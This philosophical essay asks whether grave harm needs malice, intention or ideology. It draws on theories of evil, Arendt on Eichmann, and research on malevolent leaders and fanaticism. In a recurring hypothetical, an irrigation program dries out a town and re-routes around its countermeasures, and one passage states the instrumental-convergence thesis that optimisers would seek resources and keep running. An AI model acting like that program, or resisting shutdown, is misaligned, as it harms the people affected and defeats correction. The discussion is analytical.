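# Whether harmful outcomes require intention, emotion or ideology in the agent causing them

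## What it would mean for harm to require a motive

Moral philosophers, criminal lawyers, researchers on atrocity and computer scientists have all argued over whether an agent needs a hostile motive to do grave harm. A motive is the reason, desire or feeling that moves an agent to act, such as hatred, greed, fear or devotion to a cause. People commonly judge threats by motive, asking whether a neighbour hates them or a rival government means them harm. This habit is old and often sensible, but it conflates several things that can occur separately, and software that takes consequential actions has made the differences between them harder to ignore.

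An invented case shows where the gaps are. A town of a few thousand people takes all its water from one river. One summer the river fails. The crops die, the hospital closes, and forty people are dead before the tankers arrive. The story has six versions, and the losses are identical in every one. In the first, an enemy upstream diverts the river because he hates the townspeople and wants them to suffer. In another, a movement diverts it to drive out people who, its members believe, have no right to the valley. Or a farmer diverts it to water almonds that he can sell. Or an engineer misreads a drawing and closes the wrong gate. Or a computer program that controls the district's irrigation gates sets them to whatever positions maximise crop yield, and the town's supply does not figure in the sum. Or nobody touches the river and it simply doesn't rain. (The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan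 Fiske used a similar story about a water shortage in an experiment on how people judge harm.)

The question of occurrence is whether such a loss could happen without a motive. The question of blame is whether the loss is evil, or anybody's fault, when no bad motive lies behind it. The question of prediction is whether knowing the motive would help the mayor foresee what is coming, since she has to decide whether to spend the town's money on a second pipeline. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, someone can think the farmer far less wicked than the enemy and still expect him to do more damage over ten years, because almonds pay every summer and the enemy's hatred may end when he dies.

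The word "evil" makes it especially easy to confuse blame with prediction, because calling someone evil can imply a prediction about their behavior that nobody has argued for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) notes that some people who use the word this way imply a fixed character that will keep producing evil acts whatever anyone does, so that isolation or execution can seem the only fitting response. Other people call someone evil without implying any of this.

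### Harm that adjusts

If natural causes count, harm can clearly occur without a motive, since droughts kill people. Philosophers use the term "natural evil" for bad states of affairs that result from neither the intentions nor the negligence of a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives hurricanes and toothaches as examples, and contrasts them with moral evils such as murder and lying.

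The dispute is about a narrower class of harm, which is large, persists, and adjusts when people try to stop it. Suppose the town digs a new channel to tap the river higher up. The drought doesn't respond to the channel, so the town gets water if there is any up there. The engineer opens the gate and apologises once somebody rings him. The enemy and the members of the movement walk up the valley and block the new channel too. The farmer may do the same if the channel leaves him with less water, though the town could pay him to stop, which would hardly work with the enemy. The program detects less water in the fields on its next run and resets whatever gates it controls to get the water back.

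William James described this difference in his *Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo, when he meets a wall, climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. The filings have a fixed path, which leads to the magnet only by accident, while Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path as often as he needs to. A drought, like the filings, doesn't look for a way round obstacles, but an adversary does, which is probably a good part of why adversaries frighten people more than weather does.

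Harm can keep recurring despite efforts to prevent it even when the agent causing it does not want it, as the farmer's case shows. His goal is to keep his water, and he works around anything that threatens it. The town therefore goes thirsty again each time, though he never seeks that result. The contested question is what an agent needs in order to pursue a goal this persistently, and whether that must include hatred, ideology or any feeling.

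### Intention and its neighbours

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, either as an end or as a means. The enemy intends the town's thirst as an end, while the movement intends it as a means of emptying the valley. For the farmer, the thirst is a side effect, a result that an agent may foresee but doesn't pursue as either an end or a means. A rough test is to imagine that the town gets water anyway, say from an undiscovered spring. The enemy's and the movement's plans would then fail, but the farmer's would still succeed, and he might even be relieved.

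The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with a pair of cases that is standard in the ethics of war. A terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a strategic bomber aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally.

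In ordinary speech, the adverb "intentionally" covers more cases than the noun "intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man earns money by pumping water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He neither intends nor desires the harm, yet he counts as poisoning the household intentionally. *Contrastive Intentions*, a philosophical paper, gives a starker example. A billionaire offers a man named Ben a large sum to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts, discovers a family inside and wishes no one dead, but begrudgingly carries on because he will get nothing if he stops. He does not behave like someone set on killing, since he is not looking for ways to make sure the family dies and would have no reason to push them back in if they climbed out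 of a window. But it would be very strange to say that he killed them by accident. Disputes over whether somebody "meant" a harm often depend on the difference between harming someone intentionally and intending the harm.

Criminal lawyers need finer grades. Their term for the mental state that an offence requires is mens rea, and the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures, has four kinds:

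- A person acts purposely towards a result when it is his conscious object to cause it. The Code treats "intentionally" as a synonym.
- He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow.
- Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the disregard is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence is the failure to perceive such a risk when he should have been aware of it, where the failure is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take.

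The enemy and the movement's members act purposely. The farmer acts knowingly if he has done the arithmetic, and recklessly if he suspects the truth and chooses not to check. The engineer is negligent if any competent colleague would have caught the mistake, and reckless if he ignored a warning. He is neither if the drawing was wrong and he had no way to tell.

Hatred does not appear on this scale. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the four states run from most to least culpable. The Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" because they had no fixed meaning. If a statute does not specify the required mental state, recklessness is enough. This scheme dominates American criminal law, but Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* describes a rival view as widespread among contemporary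 philosophers and theorists of criminal law. On that view, blame depends on how well a person's reasoning, as revealed by his actions, responds to reasons. The farmer would be to blame because he gave no weight to forty lives, whichever of the four states he was in. Neither approach makes malice a general condition of blame.

Malice is wanting someone else to be harmed for its own sake. It can motivate an intention, but an intention doesn't require it. An emotion is a felt state such as hatred, anger or fear, and an ideology is a shared set of beliefs and values about who counts, who is an enemy and what may be done. People can have any of these without the others. A clerk in the movement may sign the order to close the gates and feel nothing. A terror bomber may grieve over the deaths he intends, while a strategic bomber may relish deaths his plan does not need. Hatred often leads to no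 action, and another neighbour upstream may loathe the town all his life without ever touching a gate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alex, who takes pleasure in watching Carol's extreme suffering but did not cause it. Carol doesn't know about his pleasure and is no worse off for it, but philosophers disagree about whether Alex does something evil by enjoying her suffering.

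A person can intend a harm and cause that same harm without causing it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

### Agents, optimisers and goals

Of the six, the irrigation program is the hardest to classify. In very general terms, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and the standard theory in philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, explains action by the desires, beliefs and intentions that cause it in the right way. Whether the program has such states depends on what is required to have them. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach, it is appropriate to ascribe them when doing so yields successful predictions, and anyone who treats the program as wanting a big harvest will correctly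 predict how it operates the gates. Realists require the right internal states with the right contents, and for them the question is open. A more modest notion, minimal agency, requires no mental representation and covers bacteria, but it does require metabolism, which excludes the program. That may make it a good account of life, but it is a poor guide to the harm a system can do, because the program it excludes could dry out a valley.

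Computer scientists have written definitions of agency with machines in mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A thermostat is a borderline case. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore fails on its own but passes when considered together with the process that created it. The irrigation program would pass if it learned from fresh measurements how its gates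 affect the fields. If it followed a timetable from last year, it would fail, though the office that draws up the timetables might pass.

"Optimiser" is the more useful word for the program because it doesn't imply a mind or feelings. An optimiser selects actions by how well they score on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser under this definition, because the search was done by the person who designed it.

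*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, though weakly, since a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball down makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. A tree also qualifies, although Flint does not class it as a goal-directed agent. The definition's breadth is a drawback, because it would arguably include an epidemic too, and a town that treated epidemics and saboteurs as the same kind of problem would handle both badly.

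Both optimisers and people can have terminal goals, which they pursue for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else. Philosophers of action describe this structure as a chain in which a person does one thing in order to do another, until she reaches something she does for its own sake. The farmer opens the gate to flood the orchard, floods the orchard to sell almonds, and sells almonds to keep a farm that he loves. The program's chain is shorter. It seeks water to increase yield, which is its terminal goal, and the town's need for water is not part of the chain.

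The ordinary categories fit such a system badly. The program selects the diversion because of what it does for yield, which looks like intending a means, but it is unclear whether any commitment or desire lies behind the selection. If its model includes the river level at the town, it "foresees" the shortage in the sense that it computes a number, but it gives that number no weight. "Indifference" fits poorly too, because an indifferent person is someone who could have cared. Recklessness requires conscious disregard, and negligence requires someone who should have known better. The *Model Penal Code* defines persons as natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, and does not mention machines. The older division of evils into moral and natural would class the program's harm with hurricanes unless some human's intention or negligence lay behind it, even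 though the program, unlike a hurricane, can re-route around a new channel.

### The main views

Philosophers of evil disagree mostly about blame. Some hold that an act is evil only if it springs from malice or a similar motive, and others that foreseeable, intolerable harm is enough if the wrong that produced it has no excuse. One influential view among researchers on atrocity is that hatred and ideology cause the worst harm people do. Theorists of goal-seeking machines argue that a sufficiently capable optimiser could do as much harm while pursuing a goal that involves neither hurting nor protecting people. Their reason, known as the thesis of instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different terminal goals would share instrumental ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. Critics reply that evolution gave animals the drive to dominate or survive, and that a machine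 without such drives would not be dangerous in that way. Researchers who study accidents and institutions hold that disasters can happen without anyone intending them, since ordinary errors and incentives can combine to produce one. For example, a dozen farmers can empty a river even if each takes only a modest share.

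## Whether an act must be malicious to be evil

Moral philosophers mostly use "evil" in a narrow sense, for the acts and people that deserve the strongest condemnation. This excludes natural evils such as droughts and minor wrongs such as white lies. Philosophers wrote very little about evil in this sense before the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most attempts to define evil action exactly date from the 1980s or later. The definitions differ on whether an evil act must come from a particular state of mind and, if so, whether that state is malice.

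Four cases help compare them. A sadist tortures prisoners because he enjoys it. His colleague does the same work for the wage and feels nothing. A manufacturer puts a cheap new ingredient into baby formula without testing it. The danger never occurs to him, but the ingredient contains a poison that any competent chemist would have looked for, and dozens of infants die. In the last case, the irrigation program dries out a town to maximise crop yield.

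### Accounts that require a state of mind

In 2002, the philosopher Hillel Steiner defined evil acts as "wrong acts that are pleasurable for their doer". Critics think this definition is both too broad and too narrow, because it counts a white lie as evil if the liar enjoys telling it, but excludes torture by a serial killer who takes no pleasure in it. Laurence Thomas holds that evildoers either delight in the harm or hate the person they are harming. His view includes a killer who hates his victims but doesn't enjoy harming them, and excludes one who feels neither hatred nor delight.

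In *The Roots of Evil*, Kekes proposes three conditions for an evil act: malevolence, serious and excessive harm, and the lack of a moral excuse. In his example, robbing somebody at gunpoint is bad, but torturing and murdering the victim after getting the money is evil, because the robber has gone beyond what his goal required and acted out of ill will, rage or hatred.

Paul Formosa, who defends a rival theory in *A Conception of Evil*, replies that Kekes's own examples count against him. Kekes accepts that faith, ambition and boredom can drive people to evil, but a crusader who massacres a town out of faith need not be malevolent in any normal sense. Kekes also lists negligence and stupidity among the causes of evil, and thinks people can be responsible for evil they did not intend if they lacked knowledge they ought to have had. This seems hard to reconcile with his view that evil requires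 malevolence. His notion of excess is also a problem, because if harm is excessive only when it exceeds what the evildoer needs for his goal, someone whose goal is to kill everyone can never cause excessive harm.

Todd Calder argues that evil requires a bad desire but not a malicious feeling. On his account, an evildoer desires someone's significant harm, or something that cannot be had without that harm, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if the world would be no worse had the evildoer failed to achieve it and the victim been spared. The farmer who diverts a river to his almond trees seems to fit this definition, because he wants water in his orchard that then cannot reach the town, and his almonds are worth less than the forty lives lost. But Calder has also written that an evildoer intends the victim's harm. On that stricter wording the farmer is not an evildoer, since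 the town's thirst is only a side effect of his plan.

McGinn faces the same difficulty over means and side effects in *The Uniformity of Evil*, where he defines evil as the intentional destruction of something the agent knows to be good. He excludes a robber who beats his victim to get a wallet, since the robber would be just as happy to get it without the beating. Yet his first example of an evildoer is a university administrator who ruins an innocent professor to win political points and funding, and she would presumably have accepted the points without ruining the professor.

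Eve Garrard thinks an evildoer is someone for whom a weighty reason fails to register. Suppose a man in clean clothes passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. Garrard says the child's need silences any concern for his trousers, meaning that their condition stops being a reason for anything. In a decent person the silencing is also psychological, so he doesn't think about his trousers at all. In an evildoer, concern for his trousers silences the child's need instead. Critics point out that a man who feels a faint pull towards the pond but walks on has not silenced the child's need, so Garrard would have to say he isn't an evildoer. Formosa adds the case of a torturer who hears every scream as significant and gets his thrill from knowingly breaking a sacred rule.

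The view that evil requires malice remains plausible despite counterexamples because motive sometimes seems to matter more than damage. Stephen de Wijze compares a person who kills a spouse and the spouse's lover in a fit of jealousy with a Nazi who forces a religious Jew to spit on the Torah. He judges the killings very wrong but not evil, and the humiliation evil although nobody dies. He would even call it evil to torture a lifelike robot that the torturer knows is not conscious. A common reply is that this torturer shows himself to be an evil person but does nothing evil. That may be right about the robot, but it is less convincing about the Torah case, which has a victim.

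### Card's account without motive

Claudia Card, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began her account of evil with atrocities, including the Holocaust, American slavery, the My Lai massacre and the Tuskegee syphilis experiments. Nobody seriously doubts that these were evil, and she thought the main features of evil would be easiest to see where they were largest. She defined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs".

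For Card, harm is intolerable when it takes away what a person needs for a life that is worth living from that person's own standpoint. Her examples of these needs in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001) include uncontaminated food, water and air, sleep, shelter and relationships with others. The wrongdoing behind the harm can be "negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference". In *Environmental Atrocities and Non-Sentient Life*, she describes major oil spills as carelessness but counts them as atrocities if someone is culpable for them.

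Card left motive out of her definition for several reasons. She wanted a theory that would direct attention to relieving victims' suffering, and she thought philosophers had spent too much effort on the psychology of perpetrators. People also do terrible things from many different motives, so a definition tied to one motive would miss some of these acts. She also wanted to cover evils that many people produce together, as in institutions, so by 2010 she had replaced the "culpable" wrongdoing required in her first book on the subject (2002) with "inexcusable" wrongs. Perring (2012), reviewing *Confronting Evils*, points out that such an evil may come from a group in which no member is notably malicious. Beit-Arie (2024), in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?*, argues that human-caused climate change meets Card's definition.

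*Genocide and Social Death* (Card, 2003) describes a dispute over whether Stalin's famine of the 1930s was genocide. Some critics deny that it was, because Stalin wanted grain to trade for industrial materials and did not aim at the deaths of the millions who starved. The genocide scholar Israel Charny answers that Stalin foresaw the deaths, and that this is enough. On Card's definition, which does not require intent, the famine is an evil whether or not it was genocide, because the starvation was foreseeable and a wish for industrial materials does not excuse it.

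Some critics say that the word "inexcusable" brings motive back into Card's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Card's evildoers must foresee the harm and want something that does not justify it, which restricts their motives. This is a fair point, but a limited one, because the motives that fail to justify the harm include greed, laziness and the wish to get home early, none of which is close to malice. Card's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" also seems to require less than actual foresight, so it would cover the formula manufacturer, who did not foresee the harm but should have.

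*Confronting Evils*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises a deeper objection. Card calls suffering intolerable when nobody should have to endure it, but the reviewer doubts that anyone can always tell which suffering fits that description without first knowing why people suffered it. One historian has blamed the Bengal famine of 1943 on Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians, while another writer has attributed it to a combination of wartime disasters. The hunger was the same either way, but only the first explanation makes the famine indisputably evil. The reviewer also suspects that without malevolence, the idea of evil becomes indistinguishable from ordinary moral judgement, which already weighs reasons against results.

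Formosa raises a different objection, using the example of Dave, who normally never drinks. Dave hears that his closest friend has died, gets drunk in a bar and drives home. Another car swerves to avoid him and hits a tree, killing a family of five, and the next day he is overcome with guilt. Card's definition seems to make this an evil, but Formosa expects most people to call it very wrong but not evil. Card could accept that it is an evil more easily than it first appears, because she judges acts, and calling the deaths an evil does not make Dave an evil man. Dave's grief and remorse, rather than his lack of malice, make the case seem less bad, since a man who drove home drunk every Friday and felt nothing afterwards would also have lacked malice.

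### Kramer's list and Formosa's combination

Matthew Kramer's view falls between Card's and those that require malice. He argues that evil actions come from sadism, heartlessness or recklessness, so the perpetrator must have a discreditable state of mind but need not want anyone to suffer. Formosa objects that people also do evil out of anger or fear, and that any such list will be incomplete or ad hoc.

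His own theory requires no particular motive. He proposes that an act is evil if it is a wrong for which the agent is at least partly responsible, if it inflicts harm that would normally end or wreck a life, and if the agent deserves the very strongest condemnation once everything relevant has been weighed. The relevant factors include the agent's motive, intention, circumstances and reaction to the act, and the degree of harm intended. This handles the awkward cases, but "deserves the strongest condemnation" is close to what "evil" means, so the theory leaves most of the decision to whoever is judging the act.

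The table applies the accounts that set more definite conditions to the three human cases.

| What an evil act requires | Sadist | Torturer who feels nothing | Negligent manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in wrongdoing | Evil | Not evil | Not evil |
| Delight or hatred | Evil | Not evil | Not evil |
| Malevolence | Evil | Only if his cruelty shows ill will | Not evil |
| Desire for harm, for an unworthy goal | Evil | Evil | Not evil |
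| Silencing of decisive reasons | Disputed | Evil | Not evil if he never noticed the danger |
| Foreseeable intolerable harm, without excuse | Evil | Evil | Evil |
| Sadism, heartlessness or recklessness | Evil | Evil | Only if he ignored a known risk |

A torturer who feels nothing may not be responsible for what he does if he is a psychopath, unable to care about other people or moral rules. Some philosophers, known as motivational internalists, hold that nobody can truly believe an act is wrong and be completely unmoved by that belief. On their view, a psychopath understands at most that he is breaking a convention. Their opponents say that moral knowledge requires only intellect, which psychopaths have. If the internalists are right, the torturer's total lack of feeling may mean that he is not an evildoer.

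Since Aristotle, philosophers have accepted ignorance as an excuse only when the person is not to blame for it. A man who shoots into bushes on a country estate, with no reason to think anyone is hiding there, has that excuse. The manufacturer can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know, because he is to blame for not knowing. He is more to blame if he stayed away from the laboratory because he half suspected what the tests would show.

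The irrigation program is not evil under any of these accounts. Garrard's description comes closest, since the program gives no weight to the town's shortage. But her theory concerns agents who ought to respond to moral reasons, and Card's requires a wrongdoer. Card could still condemn the people behind the program, such as an engineer who connected it to the gates without asking who else drank from the river.

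### Arendt on Eichmann

The best-known argument that evil needs no malice comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In 1961 she reported from Jerusalem for *The New Yorker* on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi camps. Ten years earlier she had written of a "radical evil" that made human beings superfluous and had no humanly understandable motive. But she found nothing demonic in Eichmann, and attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness", by which she meant a failure to reflect on what he was doing, not stupidity. In a passage that Barry quotes in *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, she wrote that the trouble with Eichmann was that so many others were like him, and that they were "terribly and terrifyingly normal". Her phrase "the banality of evil" describes the motives and character of such people, not their deeds.

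Later writers disputed the portrait. In *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), David Cesarani argues that Eichmann was not a fanatic at first, but learned during his SS career to treat Jews as an enemy and became a willing organiser of genocide. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), which draws on his writings and recorded conversations from Argentina before his capture. Among Nazi sympathisers there, he was proud of his work and regretted that more Jews had not been killed. On her reading, the dull official in the dock was a part he played for the court. He may also have been performing for his admirers in Argentina, but he had much less reason to disguise his views there than when he was on trial for his life.

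Arendt was therefore probably wrong about Eichmann. Some of her defenders reply that by thoughtlessness she meant an inability to see things from anyone else's standpoint, and that a convinced antisemite can have this failing as badly as a bureaucrat with no ideology. They can then still call Eichmann thoughtless, but they give up the claim that he had no ideological motives.

Arendt's general claim, that people can do enormous evil from ordinary motives, is more defensible than her account of Eichmann. It has lost its most famous example, but a single fanatic cannot refute it. Research on the perpetrators of mass killing would have to establish how often it is true. The moral point, that an act can be evil without being malicious, does not depend on the history. *A Conception of Evil* contrasts a camp guard, who directly intends to hurt people, with a bureaucrat who aims at efficient transport,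 knows very well what awaits the passengers and does not let it worry him. Few people would hesitate to call the bureaucrat's work evil.

Normal perpetrators are a problem for the idea that evil deeds come from evil people. If the guards at a camp differed from everyone else only in their situation, either nearly everyone is evil or a person can do evil without being evil. Barry calls this the banality dilemma.

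### Hurricanes, snakes and software

People fear hurricanes but do not, on reflection, resent them, and P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests why. If a stranger treads on a man's hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if the stranger did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives him reason for real resentment. Strawson concluded that resentment is a response to the quality of another person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference shown in that person's conduct. An excuse such as "he didn't see your hand" works by showing that the act expressed no ill will or disregard. People tend to put resentment aside when dealing with a very young child or someone who is severely deranged, and think instead about how to manage or treat the person.

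Strawson's idea does not support requiring malice, because indifference is enough to warrant resentment. Malice may not be sufficient for blame either. Susan Wolf imagines Jojo, whose father is a dictator who enjoys having innocent people tortured. The father raises Jojo to share his values, and Jojo grows up to torture people too. Wolf argues that Jojo is not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

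Hurricanes and rattlesnakes cannot do evil, however much damage they cause, because they are not moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports universal agreement that an evildoer must be morally responsible for the act. Card exempts natural events only when moral agents neither cause them nor could prevent them, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Atrocity Paradigm*, so a flood that a competent water authority would have stopped is not exempt.

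In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that dividing evil into moral and natural leaves no proper place for harm done by autonomous software, and they proposed a third kind, artificial evil. They judge an action by its effect on whatever it acts on, and do not require the agent to have feelings or intentions. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they separated accountability from responsibility. They argued that a program can be the accountable source of an evil if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct control and changes its own rules, even though it makes no sense to blame it as one would a person. The fitting response, in their view, is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

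On this view the irrigation program would count as a source of evil, at least if it adapts its own rules. But Floridi and Sanders use "evil" in close to its broad sense, which covers bad states of affairs in general, so most of the philosophers above could accept their conclusion without changing their views on condemnation. The proposal's real advantage is practical, because it gives the town a reason to disconnect the program without first settling whether the program has a mind.

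Scholars disagree about whether theories of evil can help anyone foresee harm. Card and Kekes argue that people who do not understand evil will be unable to prevent it, while the historian Inga Clendinnen objects that calling an act evil only dismisses it as incomprehensible. Garrard answers that the label partly explains an act by tracing it to a particular kind of motivation. Even if she is right, an evil person can pose no danger. The philosopher Stanley Benn imagined a man, fully conscious but paralysed and unable to speak, who spends his life hating everyone around him and rejoicing in their misfortunes. Barry agrees that this man is evil, and compares him to a crystal vase in bubble wrap, which is still fragile although it will not break. The irrigation program, by contrast, is a danger to the town although it has no malice.

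## The view that hatred and ideology cause the worst harm

Some researchers on atrocity hold that the worst things people have done to one another came from leaders and movements that had armies to act on their hatreds or doctrines, and they expect the same to hold in future. Benn's paralysed man hates everybody but lacks the power to hurt anyone, whereas Stalin had that power and his regime killed millions.

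Two essays make this case at length. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on the personalities of leaders, while *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus and several co-authors, 2026) focuses on beliefs. Their authors are longtermists, who think that the effects of present choices on the very distant future matter enormously, so they study past atrocities mainly as a guide to future risks.

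### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann use "malevolence" to mean high levels of at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain, and sadism is the only one of the four traits that amounts to malice. The traits tend to occur together, and mild versions are common.

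The main examples for this view are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched the film over and over. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao took pleasure in watching it.

Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence in leaders as a risk factor for atrocities, not a requirement. It makes bad outcomes more likely, for instance by making a government readier to go to war, take reckless gambles or crush its critics. They call the evidence for these links fairly weak. Historians may look harder for dark traits in a leader who killed millions than in one who did not. Lawlessness and political collapse cause atrocities on their own, and also give an advantage to people willing to betray and murder their rivals. Power may also make its holders crueller.

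Althaus and Baumann grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than personalities have. But they argue that personality also matters, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm. The comparison gives this some support, though both men also inherited a more settled country than Stalin did.

Another drawback of using malevolence as a guide to danger is that people are bad at spotting it. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill later pitied him for this mistake, but didn't think he himself was wrong to trust Stalin. Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Psychologists can offer limited help, since they have mostly studied psychopaths in prison. A clever psychopath with good self-control may never be imprisoned, and a questionnaire won't identify him if he lies.

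### Certainty, hatred and violence

Beliefs are easier to observe, because fanatics tend to publish them. Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by three features. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, and usually consider a book, a leader or a party infallible. The Khmer Rouge, for example, taught that their organisation could not make mistakes. Fanatics also divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". And they are willing to use any means, including mass murder, because they believe victory will redeem the world.

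On this view, the most dangerous fanaticism requires certainty, hatred of an enemy camp and acceptance of violence. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi beliefs with some doubt and updated them on evidence, could be talked out of them. Someone with no hatred for the enemy camp would lack a reason to harm it on a large scale, and someone who hated it but rejected violence would leave it alone. Strong conviction alone is not fanaticism under this definition. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical aims for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

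Fanatics and malevolent people are overlapping groups. Many fanatics will die for their cause, which a self-centred psychopath would rarely do. A serial killer such as Ted Bundy needs no ideological cause to kill. The leaders of fanatical movements often have dark personality traits, while their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning, conformists and opportunists.

Fanaticism also makes harm persistent. The almond farmer might stop if paid, but fanatics tend to regard compromise as betrayal, and their certainty leads them into fights they are likely to lose. In 2014 the Islamic State, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, fought a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military.

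*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier and shorter statement of the same view, adds that malevolent people and fanatics may put a positive value on suffering. A sadist enjoys it, and a fanatic may think that his enemies deserve it. Althaus and his co-authors looked for this attitude in a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. They counted respondents who agreed that humanity should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for evil people, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These numbers should be read with caution, because only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the attention checks and met the other conditions for inclusion, and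 the answers had no consequences for the people who gave them. Still, the survey is some evidence that the wish for others to suffer without end extends beyond a few dictators.

### Counting the dead

The historical argument rests on the authors' list of 116 mass killings since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. Together they killed 266 million people. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68%, so the causes of those ten matter far more than the causes of the rest. The authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of them, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they split into three entries. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule over the Congo.

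They use "major driver" to mean that fanaticism was at least among the handful of most important causes. They think it was plausibly the single most important cause of the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

The essay's percentages are based only on events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths, or 69%, and non-fanatical actors for 40 million, or 16%. About 39 million deaths, or 15%, fall in neither group. Even if fanatical actors had no part in any of the smaller events, their share of the full 266 million deaths would still be about 65%.

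Other choices matter somewhat more. Adjusting for the size of the world's population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven. The death tolls for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another nineteenth-century Chinese conflict) and Leopold's Congo include deaths from hunger and disease, because the records are too poor to separate them from killings. The authors estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts.

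Deciding who counts as a fanatic also takes judgement, and the authors, who say they are not historians, are unsure about many of their classifications. Such judgements can also shift. According to Kikuchi's *The Intolerant Ideology of the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom*, scholars once treated the Taiping movement as a forerunner of the Chinese Revolution, but that interpretation later collapsed. Still, no plausible reclassification of one rebellion would overturn the result. The Second World War, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping together almost certainly account for more than 100 million deaths.

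### Why only intended deaths count

The most obvious omission from the list is the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to rapidly transform Chinese farming and industry. The famine killed around 30 million people, easily enough to rank among the ten worst events. Althaus and his co-authors leave it out because the deaths appear to have been the unintended result of delusional theories about agriculture. They also leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million, on the grounds that colonialism and laissez-faire economics made natural droughts worse but nobody engineered starvation. They include Stalin's famine in Ukraine because there is evidence that he deliberately worsened it to break independence movements.

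In 2020, Althaus and Baumann listed the Great Leap Forward among the atrocities in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao were directly involved. The two accounts are compatible only because they are about different questions. Mao was a malevolent, fanatical leader whose ideological policy caused the famine, but he doesn't seem to have been trying to starve anyone.

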